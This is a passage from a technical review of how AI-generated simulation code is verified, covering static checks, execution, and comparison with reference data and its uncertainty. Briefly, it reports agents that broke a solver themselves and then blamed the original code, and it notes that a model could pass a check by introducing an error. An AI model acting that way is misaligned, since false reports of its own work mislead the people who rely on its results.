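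One report to GPT-5.4 listed a diffusion coefficient of 1.0 where the specification required 30.0. Such a report can help the model fix an error if the specification matches the request, but it can make the model break a correct file if the model misread the request when it wrote the specification. In 28 of the 35 cases where GPT-5.4 mini's score fell, the second problem occurred, and the model introduced a real violation by removing a supposed one.

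GPT-5.4's files matched the requests less well after the verifier's report, but an execution check would have missed this because more of them were runnable (143, compared with 132 at the start and 138 after the self-check).

To confirm the cause, Song and Liu corrected a third of the correctable mistakes in three models' specifications, then two thirds, then all of them. The report's score improved relative to the self-check's at every step. Once all the correctable mistakes were fixed, the report scored higher for all three models, by 0.012 to 0.047. Both conditions used the same corrected specification, so the gain came from having a program make the comparison.

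GPT-5.4 extracted the most accurate specifications of the seven models, yet the report worsened its results more than those of most other models. Average accuracy is not enough because the harm depends on whether the particular mistakes in a specification lead to edits in the code. The study allowed only one repair, so it does not show whether further rounds would undo the damage or add to it.

### A grammar for molecular dynamics

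Most simulation packages don't state their equations as openly as MOOSE does, but rules can still check the grammar of their input scripts. In *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026) built such a check for LAMMPS, a widely used molecular dynamics program with its own command language.

Their procedure has four stages. A *normalizer* removes comments, expands loops and replaces variables with their values. A *parser* then compares each command and its arguments with a formal grammar. Next, LAMMPS runs the script for ten steps as a quick check that it executes. Finally, a checklist for each task covers the physical settings, including the crystal dimensions, temperature, time step and heating rate. Experts applied the checklist by hand for the five older models. For the three newest, Holbrook and colleagues used an automated version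 whose results no expert had confirmed.

Eight models wrote ten scripts for each of three tasks. The tasks were to hold an aluminum crystal at room temperature, heat nickel until it melted, and fire a niobium projectile at a niobium target at 2 km/s. The counts below are totals for all eight models.

| Task | Passed the parser | Ran as written | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum at rest | 76 of 80 | 61 | 58 |
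| Heated nickel | 69 of 80 | 26 | 23 |
| Niobium impact | 48 of 80 | 11 | 1 |

Most of the failures were obvious, since 142 of the 240 scripts did not run as written. The most frequent problem was the command that selects the forces between atoms. Models often used the wrong variant for the supplied data file. To see whether this was the only obstacle, Holbrook and colleagues replaced the command in failed scripts with a dummy that applies no forces. Another 39 scripts then ran, and 23 of them met the remaining criteria.

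Silent errors were far more common on the harder task. Of the runnable scripts, 3 of 61 were wrong for aluminum, compared with 10 of 11 for the niobium impact. An error rate for AI-written simulations is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the task.

The parser caught malformed arguments and invented commands. For instance, several models tried to speed up the projectile with `velocity ... add`, which does not exist in LAMMPS. The parser does not check the order of commands, so it passed scripts by GPT-5.4 that used one command before defining the simulation box. The ten-step run exposed that mistake.

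Neither stage reliably catches a valid number in the wrong unit. The niobium scripts measured length in ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter) and time in picoseconds, so a speed of 2 km/s had to be written as 20. Many scripts gave 2000, which is 200 km/s. The grammar accepts either number. A rule could catch the mistake, but only by comparing the script with a specification that includes the speed and its unit.

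Holbrook and colleagues then made the three automated stages into a tool that a coding agent could call while writing a script. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each attempted the three tasks once, and experts judged five of the six scripts correct. The incorrect one was Sonnet's script for the niobium impact, which multiplied by the lattice spacing one time too many and made the system 3.3 times too large in each direction, or about 36 times too large in volume. It passed every automated stage, but Holbrook and colleagues note that a person could find the error by examining the thermodynamic output or a picture of the atoms.

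The experiment does not show that the tool caused the large apparent improvement, to five out of six, over the results without it. The first drafts already passed the checks with few errors, so the agents hardly used the feedback for repairs. The agents also had a guide to common mistakes and far more computation per script.

*MOOSEnger* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2026) shows the same gap between a well-formed input and a correct one. The system combines documentation search, static checks of syntax and cross-references, and feedback from the solver. Together, these raised the share of MOOSE requests for which GPT-5.2 produced a runnable input from 5 to 89.5 percent. The result does not separate the effect of the static checks from that of the solver feedback. Li and colleagues stress that an input that runs may still contain the wrong equations.

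In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write inputs for GEOS, a simulator of underground flow and rock mechanics. Providing documentation and examples raised the number of inputs with a valid structure from 5 of 20 to 20 of 20, but none was acceptable because they failed requirements for the starting state or the control of the wells. All 20 passed only after fixed routines calculated these values and corrected the structure around them. In this case, rules helped more by constructing part of the input than by checking it afterward.

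### Rules from failed runs

Static rules can also record mistakes found in earlier runs. *ChronoAgentic* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes programs for the physics engine Chrono. Before the first run and after every repair, a *linter* (a program that scans code for known mistakes) applies about thirty classes of rules drawn from earlier failures. They cover outdated function names, unstable fluid-solid coupling settings, missing collision settings, and calls that do nothing and give no error message. When a failed run exposes a new mistake that a program can recognize, the developers' workflow adds a rule for it.

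Each such mistake then takes a full simulation to find the first time, but only a quick scan after that. The rules can't catch a new kind of mistake, so this design still depends on running the code and examining the results. Wang and colleagues' results also don't show how much the linter contributes. Their system met all the criteria on 82.5 percent of 80 physics scenes, but it also used numerical checks after the run and a model that examined the rendered video.

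### Errors that a run does not reveal

Checks before a run sometimes catch errors that later checks miss. Taverniers and colleagues planted seven defects in a GEOS simulation of carbon dioxide storage and switched off the checks that normally precede the run. Five defects stopped the solver or failed the physics checks on its results, but the other two went undetected. One was a negative density for the solid rock, which is impossible. The other gave the caprock, the layer that seals the carbon dioxide in, the permeability of the storage rock below it.

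The negative density went undetected because the check after the run examined only the fluid's density, and the defect did not change any other checked result enough to cause a failure. In the full system, a rule rejects the negative density before the simulation starts. The permeability error is harder to catch because it is an ordinary value in the wrong place. Finding it requires comparing the value in each layer with the value the user requested.

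An error that arose during development can also be caught without running the code. The request was to inject 2 kg of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days and then only monitor the site, but model-written inputs injected 5 or 10 kg per second and did not stop. The simulations still passed the limit check on mass conservation because the amount stored matched the amount injected. Comparing the input file with the request reveals both the wrong rate and the missing stop.

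Taverniers and colleagues chose these examples to show what their checks add, so the examples do not indicate how often such errors occur. They do show that an error a language model misses when reading code may still be detectable without running it. An experiment that compares running the code only with a model's opinion of it can therefore provide evidence against prompt-based validation, but it does not test rule-based static checks.

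## Whether running the code catches what reading misses

### What a fair comparison needs

To compare running with reading, an experimenter needs programs with known defects, each paired with a correct version. The same model should judge both versions, first from the code alone and then after running it, and the experimenter should count false alarms as well as missed defects.

The labels "correct" and "buggy" also need checking. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six newer models repeat Jin and Chen's review task. When asked to explain and fix what they rejected, the models rejected 20.3 percent of the programs labeled correct. But the released checking code for one task set never called its own tests, and dozens of the programs labeled correct had real defects. With corrected labels, the false rejection rate fell to 5.9 percent because some of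 the rejected programs were in fact buggy. The rate was 3.7 percent when the models gave only a verdict.

A fair test must also separate the effect of running the code from the effect of reviewing it again, because a model may correct itself simply by thinking again. Comparisons of whole systems can't separate these effects. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026) reports 89 percent success with its checking agent and 53 percent without it, but that agent does more than examine the results of a run.

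### Thirty-two solvers and their broken twins

*Solver to System* (Berman, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this design. Its dataset, Solver2System, starts from 32 Python programs that solve the heat equation, the wave equation, Burgers' equation (a simple model of how shocks form) or the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The programs average 58 lines. Half are adapted from open-source code, and a language model wrote the other half. For each program, the team made a broken version that still runs, for instance by flipping a sign, adding a false term or disabling a numerical step. The broken solvers tend to blow up, oscillate or output "not a number" values.

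Each version comes in four forms, for a total of 256 scripts. The first keeps the original comments, the second has no comments, and the third has misleading comments from a solver for a different equation. The fourth has no comments and replaces the names of variables and functions with placeholders such as `foobar1`. All four forms compute the same thing, so they test whether a model follows the program's logic or its comments and names.

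The model first read a script and judged whether it would produce a physically correct solution, answering yes or no and giving a score from 0 to 10. It could then take up to six actions, either rewriting and running the program or running a separate diagnostic on the source code and saved numbers, before confirming or revising its answer. Berman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking switched off and on, and the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash at low and high thinking. No agent received reference values, so each had to work out what a correct solution should look like.

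Running the code improved accuracy in all four settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking gained the most, 9.3 percentage points, or about 24 scripts. Gemini 3.7 Flash at high thinking had already judged 93 percent of the scripts correctly by reading, and it gained 1.9 points, or about five scripts. This gain removed roughly a quarter of its remaining errors, but every solver appears in eight scripts, so one or two solvers could account for all of it.

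| Model | Broken scripts identified after running | Pairs with the broken version scored higher, before and after running |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 121 of 128 | 12%, then 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 120 of 128 | 15%, then 6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, low thinking | 123 of 128 | at or near zero |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, high thinking | 124 of 128 | at or near zero |

By the end, all four agents identified nearly all the broken scripts, so the weaker model's errors were mainly false alarms. Given misleading comments, Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking accepted only a quarter of the valid solvers, even after running them. This is partly because textbook solvers are crude, and a model may reject a program for real shortcomings even though the dataset counts it as valid. But even a strict judge should score the valid version above the broken one, and the last column of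 the table shows how often the agents scored the broken one higher.

On that measure, running the code did not help Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking. In some cases the agent withdrew a correct verdict that a solver was broken. With thinking on, the same model cut its reversed rankings by more than half. Gemini 3.7 Flash never withdrew a correct verdict after running the code.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

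To repair code in a checking loop, a model must locate the defect as well as recognize that the code is broken. Berman and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the agents' explanations with the actual defects whenever an agent correctly judged a solver to be broken. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, 31 percent of the explanations missed every defect and 21 percent contained a false claim about the code. Gemini 3.7 Flash's explanations always identified at least one real defect, and 3 to 5 percent contained false claims. A human expert graded 20 of the explanations and agreed with Gemini 3.1 Pro on at least 18 of them by each measure.

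One broken Burgers solver had a reversed sign in its velocity update. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the program, got "not a number" values and attributed them to the shock speed calculation, which was correct. Gemini 3.7 Flash found the sign error by reading the code and used the run to find when the solution blew up.

The stronger model failed differently on a wave equation. It missed a false forcing term, ran the program and found that the saved values matched its expectations within a tolerance. But the simulation that produced those values already contained the error, and the diagnostic didn't target the false term. In early trials, agents also rewrote a solver, introduced a defect and then reported it as a fault in the original. Berman and colleagues call this "self-inflicted evidence". Their procedure now shows the agent the original code again before it submits an answer.

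The experiment had no group that got a second look without the tools, so some of the gain may come from the second look rather than the tools. That share is probably small, because a second reading helped OpenAI models little when Song and Liu tested them on MOOSE inputs, though the task and models were different.

A separate experiment by Berman and colleagues suggests that defects are easier to see in a program's output than in its code. Eight open-weight models each received a solver's code, its equations, a description in words and a table of numerical results, and had to say whether one of the four disagreed with the rest. The models reported a disagreement in 63 percent of cases when the code was broken, 88 percent when the table came from the broken solver, and 47 percent when everything agreed. The defect therefore raised the rate above the false-alarm level by 16 points when it was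 in the code and by 41 points when it showed in the results. Unlike the agents in the main experiment, these models could compare the numbers with the equations and the description.

### Imagined runs and real ones

A language model can also trace a program without running it, by writing out what each step would do. *SolidCoder* (Lee and Huang, 2026) compares this with real execution on ordinary programming tasks. In one example, the task is to rotate the list [1, 2, 3] one place to the right. The program passed in the written trace, but when executed it returned [2, 3, 1] instead of [3, 1, 2].

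SolidCoder prompts the model to list edge cases before planning a solution. It then runs the code and tests properties that any correct output must have, such as a sorted list containing the same items as the original. These tests are the programming equivalent of limit checks. Lee and Huang removed one part of the system at a time and measured how many of 165 competition problems GPT-4o solved.

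| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% |
| Imagined runs in place of real ones | 69.1% |
| Real runs that detect only crashes | 65.4% |
| No imagined trace before the real run | 64.0% |
| No list of edge cases before planning | 53.3% |

Running the code added 7.9 points, or about 13 problems, while thinking about edge cases in advance added 23.7 points. The system that ran the code but checked only for crashes did slightly worse than the one that imagined its runs, so how much running the code helped depended on having something to test. The imagined trace was still useful as a first filter. These results come from one older model and one set of problems.

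The result applies only partly to scientific code. A competition problem has exact answers and runs in seconds, whereas a simulation produces approximate numbers, so checks on its properties need tolerances and passing them is weaker evidence that the code is correct. But imagined traces become less reliable as the number of steps grows, and a simulation may take millions. Real runs should therefore have a larger advantage over imagined ones in science, if there is a reliable way to check the output. An unreliable check can make performance worse. When CodeSIM, the system on which SolidCoder builds, was tested with added test cases whose exact answers came from the model, its performance fell by 9.3 points.

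### Letting models test their own simulations

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tests whether more recent models write better engineering code when they can run it. The 17 tasks concern finite element analysis, which divides a structure into small cells to compute how it deforms. Each of six models attempted every task ten times, five by writing the code in a single response and five as an agent that could run and revise its code. The agent had no reference results and had to write its own tests.

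Across the 102 combinations of model and task, the success rate rose in 41, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 49. DeepSeek V4 Flash's overall rate doubled from 32.9 to 65.9 percent. GPT-5.6 Luna became more likely to succeed at least once in three attempts (80.6 percent, up from 70.6), but its chance of succeeding in all three stayed at about 38 percent. With a more elaborate agent, 31 combinations improved and 18 got worse, partly because many runs exhausted their budget.

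Hamdi and colleagues then examined 249 cases in which an agent could run its code but still submitted a wrong program. Language models classified the failures. In 73 percent of them, the agent had tested too few situations. One solver passed every test on a perfect cube but failed on a distorted mesh. In 28.5 percent, the tests shared an assumption or an error with the code. Kimi K3, for example, misinterpreted a material parameter and used the same misinterpretation to calculate the expected results.

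Having a second model do the testing helped. The tester received the task description and a compiled program that it could run but not read. In one case, the first version of a program matched an exact solution to about 11 decimal places, but the tester found that it failed under other loads. The tester later found that shifting the whole boundary sideways moved an interior point by the wrong amount. Two corrections fixed the program. With GPT-6 Astra writing the code and Claude Fable 5.1 testing it, the chance that three attempts would all succeed was 88.8 percent. In single responses, the two models had reached 68.8 and 79.4 percent. Hamdi and colleagues did not run either model as an agent on its own, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from the separate tester.

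### Checking a reproduction without the published answer

Known special cases can supply expected values that the model did not invent. *Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses them in PhysVEC, a system of agents that reproduces figures from physics papers. PhysVEC checks its programs without consulting the published result, which Deng and colleagues use only to score the finished work.

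One agent writes the program, and a second tests its functions separately and together until everything runs. A third agent then checks the science in three ways:

1. It reads the code against a list of requirements that experts wrote for the task, such as the terms in the equation and the accuracy settings.
2. It changes the program to a special case with a known answer and runs it. One such case has two sites, two particles of opposite spin and no interaction between them. Each particle has an energy of −1 in the chosen units, so the program must return −2, within 5 percent.
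3. It raises the accuracy settings until the result stops changing.

In a worked example, an agent had to find how particles spread out in a trap. Reading the code against the list revealed two modeling mistakes, the wrong trap depth and a missing rescaling of the density. The corrected program passed the special cases, and the agent then ran it with 80 solver passes instead of 40 to confirm that the result had converged. A simpler agent, which had documentation and error messages but none of these checks, produced an off-center density with large oscillations because its calculation had not converged.

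PhysVEC reproduced more results than the simpler agents, but Deng and colleagues tried the scientific checks on only five tasks. The simpler agents also lacked the experts' list, so the comparison does not show how much running the code contributed. The method still needs experts, who wrote the requirements and known answers for every task.

### Which errors each method can find

Some errors depend on values that arise only during a run. A static rule can compare the time step with a stability limit, but in a fluid that limit often depends on the speed of the flow. In the graphene furnace, the gas speeds up about fourfold as it warms, so for a simple time-stepping scheme, a step that just meets the limit at the inlet would be about four times too long in the hot zone. The number of solver passes needed for convergence is also rarely apparent from the code.

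Accumulated error can escape even a short run. Consider a swinging weight and a program that assumes, during each time step Δt, that the velocity and acceleration keep their initial values. For small swings, each step multiplies the amplitude by

√(1 + (ωΔt)²)

where ω is the angular frequency. If ωΔt is 0.01, the factor is 1.00005. After 100 steps the amplitude is 0.5 percent too large, which many tolerances would allow. After 10,000 steps, or about 16 swings, it is 65 percent too large. A specialist could predict this from the code because the formula is known. Most research simulations have no such formula, so the practical test is a long run, checked against conservation of energy or repeated with a smaller step.

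Reading the code takes less effort than running it when the mistake is a visible term or number. Reading can also catch errors that do not show up in a particular run, such as the missing viscosity in the porous-rock example or a plotting script that bypasses the simulation.

Neither method reliably finds a misunderstanding of the request. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) had Claude models build simulations of factories and warehouses. Of 243 attempts, 30 ended in silent errors. A short trial run caught none of them. Eight checks on the simulation's behavior, such as whether items were conserved, flagged 16 of the 30. Fifteen of those 16 were the same mistake, counting a worker as busy during a break. The checks also wrongly flagged 21 of the 207 valid simulations.

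Nine of the silent errors came from a request stating that demand "has doubled". The starting model already included the doubling, but the agent doubled demand again in all nine attempts. The resulting simulations were internally consistent, so nothing in their behavior looked wrong. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (2026) describes the more general problem that a request in ordinary language leaves some choices open. Different choices can lead to simulations that are all physically valid but answer different questions, and neither the code nor its output shows which question the user meant.

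### Whether better readers still need the run

The small gain for Gemini 3.7 Flash suggests that, as models improve, running the code could become unnecessary for catching errors that are visible in it. Other evidence supports this. Without running any code, Farrag's reviewers accepted only about 1 percent of buggy programs. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) made a model read more carefully by requiring it to state its premises, trace each test through the code and draw a formal conclusion. The model had to decide whether two proposed changes to a software project would pass and fail the same tests. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 78 to 89 percent on 170 difficult pairs, and reached 93 percent on 200 randomly chosen changes written by a coding agent.

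In one pair, both changes seemed to format a year in the same way. The structured reading revealed that the project had its own function named `format`, which expected a date and would fail when given a number. But running the tests would have exposed that failure without any reasoning about names. Running the code can also catch the kinds of errors that remained, which occurred when the model didn't trace some paths through the code, or guessed what an outside library did because it could not see the source.

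The defects in Solver2System were also simple. A flipped sign in a short program for a famous equation is easy to spot for a model trained on many copies of the correct line, and many of the defects had dramatic effects. Research code is longer and less familiar, and its errors may be as subtle as a slightly coarse mesh. The results of Gemini 3.7 Flash are therefore little evidence of how well it would find errors by reading such code.

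Running the code has more room to help on harder tasks. One of the finite element tasks requires the shape functions of the Specht element, which describe how a triangular piece of a thin plate bends. When 15 models answered in a single response, they solved it in only 4 of 75 attempts. Claude Opus 5 failed all five of its single-response attempts but succeeded in two of five when it could run its code. These results measure how well models write code rather than how well they judge it, but they show that execution can still help a strong model when the mathematics is less familiar.

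Better models may also need fewer runs because they choose them well. With thinking at its highest setting, Gemini 3.7 Flash used an average of 2.4 of its six actions, versus 4.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and tended to run targeted diagnostics rather than rewrite repeatedly. For ordinary software, *R2E-Gym* (2025) found that a verifier that ran tests and one that only read had complementary strengths, and that combining them worked clearly better than either alone.

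## Comparing results with reference data

Running generated code helps only if there is a way to check its output. In *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models*, Stürmer, Knack and colleagues (2026) had models translate descriptions of pipes, pumps and tanks into Modelica, a language for simulating physical systems. One coding agent could revise its work until the code ran. With the Kimi K2.5 model, 92 percent of the component functions it wrote ran, and the resulting systems could be simulated in Modelica. But in these simulations, no component matched trusted reference models to within 5 percent. The agent could not detect this because it tested only whether the code ran.

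Comparing the result with reference data would have given the agent that sign. How much a match proves depends on where the reference value comes from and how close the result has to be.

### Where reference values come from

Reference values can be measurements or results from databases of earlier calculations, such as the Materials Project, a large public collection of computed material properties. Experts also compile benchmark sets, such as Sol27LC, which lists the dimensions of 27 simple crystals. Where no published value exists, a trusted solver can run the same case to produce one.

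| Reference | What agreement supports | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Code, settings and theory together describe the real system | Errors that cancel one another |
| Database of calculations | The code reproduces the database's method | Faults in that method |
| Expert benchmark set | The whole procedure, including the choice of settings, matches an expert's | The expert's own mistakes |
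| Trusted solver, same case | The new program or input describes the same problem | Errors that both calculations share |

A mismatch is easiest to interpret when the reference rests on the same theory as the code, because the fault must then lie in the code, its settings or the reference. A mismatch with a measurement may also come from the theory, in which case changing the code won't properly fix it. A table's label doesn't reliably show whether its values were measured or calculated. NIST's attenuation coefficients for lead, for example, rely heavily on theory.

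### How close is close enough

A deviation means little until someone compares it with the uncertainty on both sides. If S is the simulated value and D the reference value, the deviation is

E = S − D

and its uncertainty is

u = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_ref²)

The first term, u_num, covers numerical error from a finite mesh, a finite time step or incomplete convergence. A developer can estimate it by refining those settings and seeing how much the result changes. The second, u_input, covers inputs known only approximately, such as a density measured to 1 percent, and the developer can estimate it by varying those inputs. The third is the uncertainty of the reference. The terms add as squares because independent errors partly cancel. A common rule is to accept the result if E is between −2u and 2u, which means accepting about 95 percent of correct results when the errors follow a bell curve.

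Benchmarks usually fix a percentage instead, and it then matters what the error is divided by. Stürmer and colleagues divide the average error of each quantity by the range over which the reference varies, and accept up to 5 percent. If a tank's level moves between 1 and 3 meters, this allows an average error of 10 centimeters. If the level moves by only 2 centimeters, it allows 1 millimeter, and if the level stays constant, the rule would divide by zero.

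PHITSBench, a collection of radiation-transport problems by Ji and Boriskina, expresses its tolerance as a score threshold. Each of its 282 tasks comes with a reference input file, and PHITS runs both that file and the model's. The score combines a fidelity mark between 0 and 1 with a mark of 0 or 1 for whether the model's file runs. For detailed distributions, the fidelity mark gives 60 percent of its weight to the shape, 25 percent to the total and 15 percent to the position of the peak. A task counts as solved when its score reaches 0.95.

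When a model writes a file from scratch, running and fidelity count equally, so a fidelity of 0.90 is enough to solve the task. When it edits an existing file, running counts for only a fifth of the score, and fidelity must reach about 0.94. The from-scratch tasks, which are the hardest, therefore have the loosest physical tolerance. A file that runs but gets all the physics wrong still scores 0.5 on them, so the number of solved tasks is more informative than the average score.

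Given the PHITS manual and the catalog of input rules, Codex CLI solved 63 of the 86 write-from-scratch tasks, and Ji and Boriskina's own agent solved 57. Their agent failed the other 29, but in 25 of those it produced a file that ran without error. Most of the failures came from a badly configured tally. In one, the task asked for a particle current per unit of energy, and the agent chose a setting that didn't divide by energy. Comparing the output with the reference run exposed these mistakes.

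### Silicon, measured and computed

The *lattice constant* of silicon is the edge length of the cube of atoms that repeats throughout the crystal. NIST's *Fundamental Physical Constants* gives a measured value of 5.431020511 Å at 22.5 °C. Its uncertainty is less than a ten-millionth of an ångström, which makes it a very good reference for testing code.

Programs often compute this length with *density functional theory*, which obtains the energy of a material from the density of its electrons. The theory needs an approximation for part of the interaction between electrons. A common choice is PBE, named after Perdew, Burke and Ernzerhof, which tends to predict slightly oversized crystals. *On the accuracy of commonly used density functional approximations* (2015) reports an average PBE error of about 1 percent for 18 insulators and semiconductors.

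For silicon, correct PBE calculations give a lattice constant near 5.47 Å. The expert calculation that accompanies Sol27LC gives 5.476 Å, which is 0.8 percent above the measured value. A tolerance of 0.5 percent around the measured value has an upper limit of 5.458 Å, so it would reject the expert's result. In a checking loop, the model would search for a nonexistent bug and could pass only by switching to another approximation or introducing an error.

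Widening the tolerance to 1 percent lets the correct value pass, but also values as low as 5.377 Å, almost 0.1 Å below what PBE should give.

Comparing PBE with PBE avoids the problem. *Lattice dynamics and structural phase stability of group-IV elemental solids* (2026) reports PBE values for silicon and its relatives that agree with earlier studies to about 0.005 Å, which can serve as u_ref. Suppose refining the settings gives a numerical uncertainty of 0.002 Å. The input uncertainty is zero, because the user specifies the crystal and the approximation exactly. Then

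u = √(0.002² + 0² + 0.005²) = 0.0054 Å

and the check accepts values within 0.011 Å of the expert's, from 5.465 to 5.487 Å. This window is less than half as wide as the 0.5 percent window around the measurement, yet it accepts correct code. The figure of 0.005 Å does not carry over to every approximation. The same study found larger disagreements with published values for a newer one called SCAN, so a SCAN reference would need more room.

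### Agents and the 27 crystals

In *DREAMS*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a team of agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the Sol27LC crystals. The agents received each crystal's element and structure but no reference values. They guessed a starting lattice constant and tightened two numerical settings until the energy changed by less than a set threshold. They then computed the energy at five cell sizes and fitted a curve to find the size with the lowest energy.

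The agents completed the calculations for all 27 crystals. Their results differed from the expert's PBE values by an average of 0.36 percent for one common crystal structure, 0.51 percent for another and 1.00 percent for the four crystals with the diamond structure. In *VASP Agent*, Xia, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report a mean deviation of 0.37 percent for their own agent on the same set, compared with 0.53 percent for DREAMS. They attribute the smaller deviation to a check that the energy curve is smooth and has its minimum inside the tested range.

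The diamond-type crystals show why the choice of reference matters. The percentages are deviations from the measured value.

| Crystal | Measured (Å) | Expert, PBE (Å) | DREAMS, PBE (Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 3.544 | 3.573 (+0.8%) | 3.556 (+0.3%) |
| Silicon | 5.415 | 5.476 (+1.1%) | 5.439 (+0.4%) |
| Germanium | 5.639 | 5.766 (+2.2%) | 5.690 (+0.9%) |
| Tin | 6.474 | 6.658 (+2.8%) | 6.553 (+1.2%) |

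The agents' values were closer to the measurements than the expert's for 25 of the 27 crystals, including silicon. This is not necessarily an advantage, because both columns use PBE and a correct PBE program should reproduce PBE's error. For silicon, the agents' value would pass a 0.5 percent check against the measurement, while the expert's would fail. But the agents' value is 0.037 Å below the expert's, about seven times the scatter among the PBE studies above, so something other than PBE itself must account for the gap. Possible causes include the numerical settings, the curve fit and the pseudopotentials, which are simplified descriptions of each atom's inner electrons.

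The measured value for silicon in this table is also lower than NIST's, by 0.016 Å. The usual calculation treats atoms as motionless, but real atoms vibrate even at absolute zero, and this vibration expands the crystal. The lower figure is consistent with a correction for that expansion. According to *Assessing the Performance of Recent Density Functionals for Bulk Solids* (2009), leaving the correction out biases the comparison in one direction, because the vibration always makes the lattice larger. The correction moves measured values away from PBE's results and toward those of LDA, an older approximation, so a change of a few thousandths of the lattice constant can affect which method looks better.

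### When results vary from run to run

A Monte Carlo simulation gives a slightly different answer with each new set of random numbers, so even a correct program won't match its reference exactly. The *standard error* describes the typical size of this variation, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of simulated particles. To compare two such results, a checker divides their difference by the combined standard error:

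z = (S − D) / √(s_S² + s_D²)

For a correct program, z falls between about −2 and 2 in 95 percent of comparisons. A fixed tolerance does not adjust for the length of the run. If a Monte Carlo program computed the transmission in the lead example with 10,000 photons, its standard error would be 0.0043, and correct code would fail the 0.005 tolerance about one time in four. With a million photons, correct code would almost never fail.

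The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of checks. Suppose a script compares 20 independent quantities, each with a 5 percent chance of rejecting a correct value. The chance that a correct program passes all of them is 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, so the script raises at least one false alarm 64 percent of the time. Testing each quantity at the 0.25 percent level (5 percent divided by 20) brings the overall rate below 5 percent, but a real error must then be larger to be detected.

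Repeated attempts make a wrong program more likely to pass. If it has a 20 percent chance of passing one random comparison, and the loop allows up to five independent runs and accepts the first pass, it will be accepted 67 percent of the time. The loop should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and count all of them.

In the detector study by Bamber and Wong, the model Qwen3.6-27B had to simulate a beam of electrons striking a silicon detector 2 mm thick. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compared the distribution of energies that individual electrons left in the silicon with that from a reference simulation. The test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. At the 1 percent level, with 100,000 electrons in each simulation, it rejects a gap of more than about 0.7 percentage points. With 1,000 electrons, the gap would have to exceed 7 points, so passing on a short run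 is much weaker evidence of agreement.

Of the 50 runs, 21 passed, giving a 95 percent confidence interval of 29 to 56 percent for the success rate. Five produced a distribution that the test rejected, and four ran but recorded no comparison, usually because the model couldn't find the reference file. Sixteen reached the limit on how much text the model can handle at once, and four ended in unresolved errors. An execution check would have accepted at least 30 runs.

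One rejected simulation had the same mean energy as the reference and a width that differed by about 2 percent. The test can detect such a difference with this many electrons, but it cannot determine whether the difference matters for the detector. A check needs a statistical test to rule out chance and a separate limit on how large a real difference may be.

The success rate may be lower on a new task, because Bamber and Wong developed their tools on the same prompt and reference that they used for the evaluation. Several runs also produced identical files, which gave identical results because the random seed was the same by default. The 50 runs therefore contain fewer than 50 independent tests of the model.

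### Seventeen models and one ecosystem

Some simulations have no single number to compare. Fachada, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Implement Agent-Based Models?*, asked 17 language models to program an ecosystem in which predators hunt prey on a grid and the prey eat food that grows back. Each model received a complete specification and had six attempts. The reference was an established version written in NetLogo, a language for such simulations.

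Fachada and colleagues ran each program that passed a short trial 30 times for 4,000 steps, first with one set of parameters and then with another that produces denser populations. They recorded six quantities over time, including the number of predators and the average energy of the prey, and reduced these curves to a few combined variables that captured at least 80 percent of the variation. They then tested whether the 30 runs differed from 30 runs of the NetLogo version, at the 1 percent level with a correction for the number of tests.

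All 35 programs that reached this comparison ran to the end and returned output in the right format, but only 20 matched the reference under both parameter sets. GPT-4.1 succeeded in all six attempts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in four, while none of GPT-4o's programs reached the comparison. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

Most programs clearly passed or failed. Every program that failed had a p-value below 0.001 for at least one parameter set, so chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. Raising the threshold from 1 to 5 percent would have rejected three of the 20 accepted programs, and it is unclear from the data whether those rejections would have been false alarms. A pass also doesn't prove that two programs are equivalent, since 30 runs can miss a small difference.

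### A matching number from a faulty calculation

DREAMS also provides a clear example of errors that cancel. Wang and colleagues asked its agents how much more strongly carbon monoxide binds at one type of site on a platinum surface than at another. The expert's answer was 0.108 eV (electronvolts). Without its verification layer, the system came within 0.2 percent of that value, although only 81 percent of the 26 essential steps had succeeded.

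The failed steps tested the thickness of the platinum slab and of the empty space above it. The calculations did not converge, and the agent picked plausible settings and continued. The answer is a difference between energies, so the resulting errors partly canceled. With the verification layer on, every step succeeded and the answer barely changed. No check on the final number could have distinguished the two calculations. Comparing intermediate values, such as the energy of the bare slab at several thicknesses, would have revealed the problem.

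Published values are a much looser reference for this quantity, with earlier PBE studies ranging from 0.10 to 0.24 eV. The agent of Xia and colleagues obtained 0.165 eV, which they consider consistent with that range, but it is about 50 percent above the expert value that DREAMS matched closely. A measured reference would be even worse, because experiments find that the molecule prefers the other site, so every correct PBE calculation would fail the comparison.

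### When the reference is at fault

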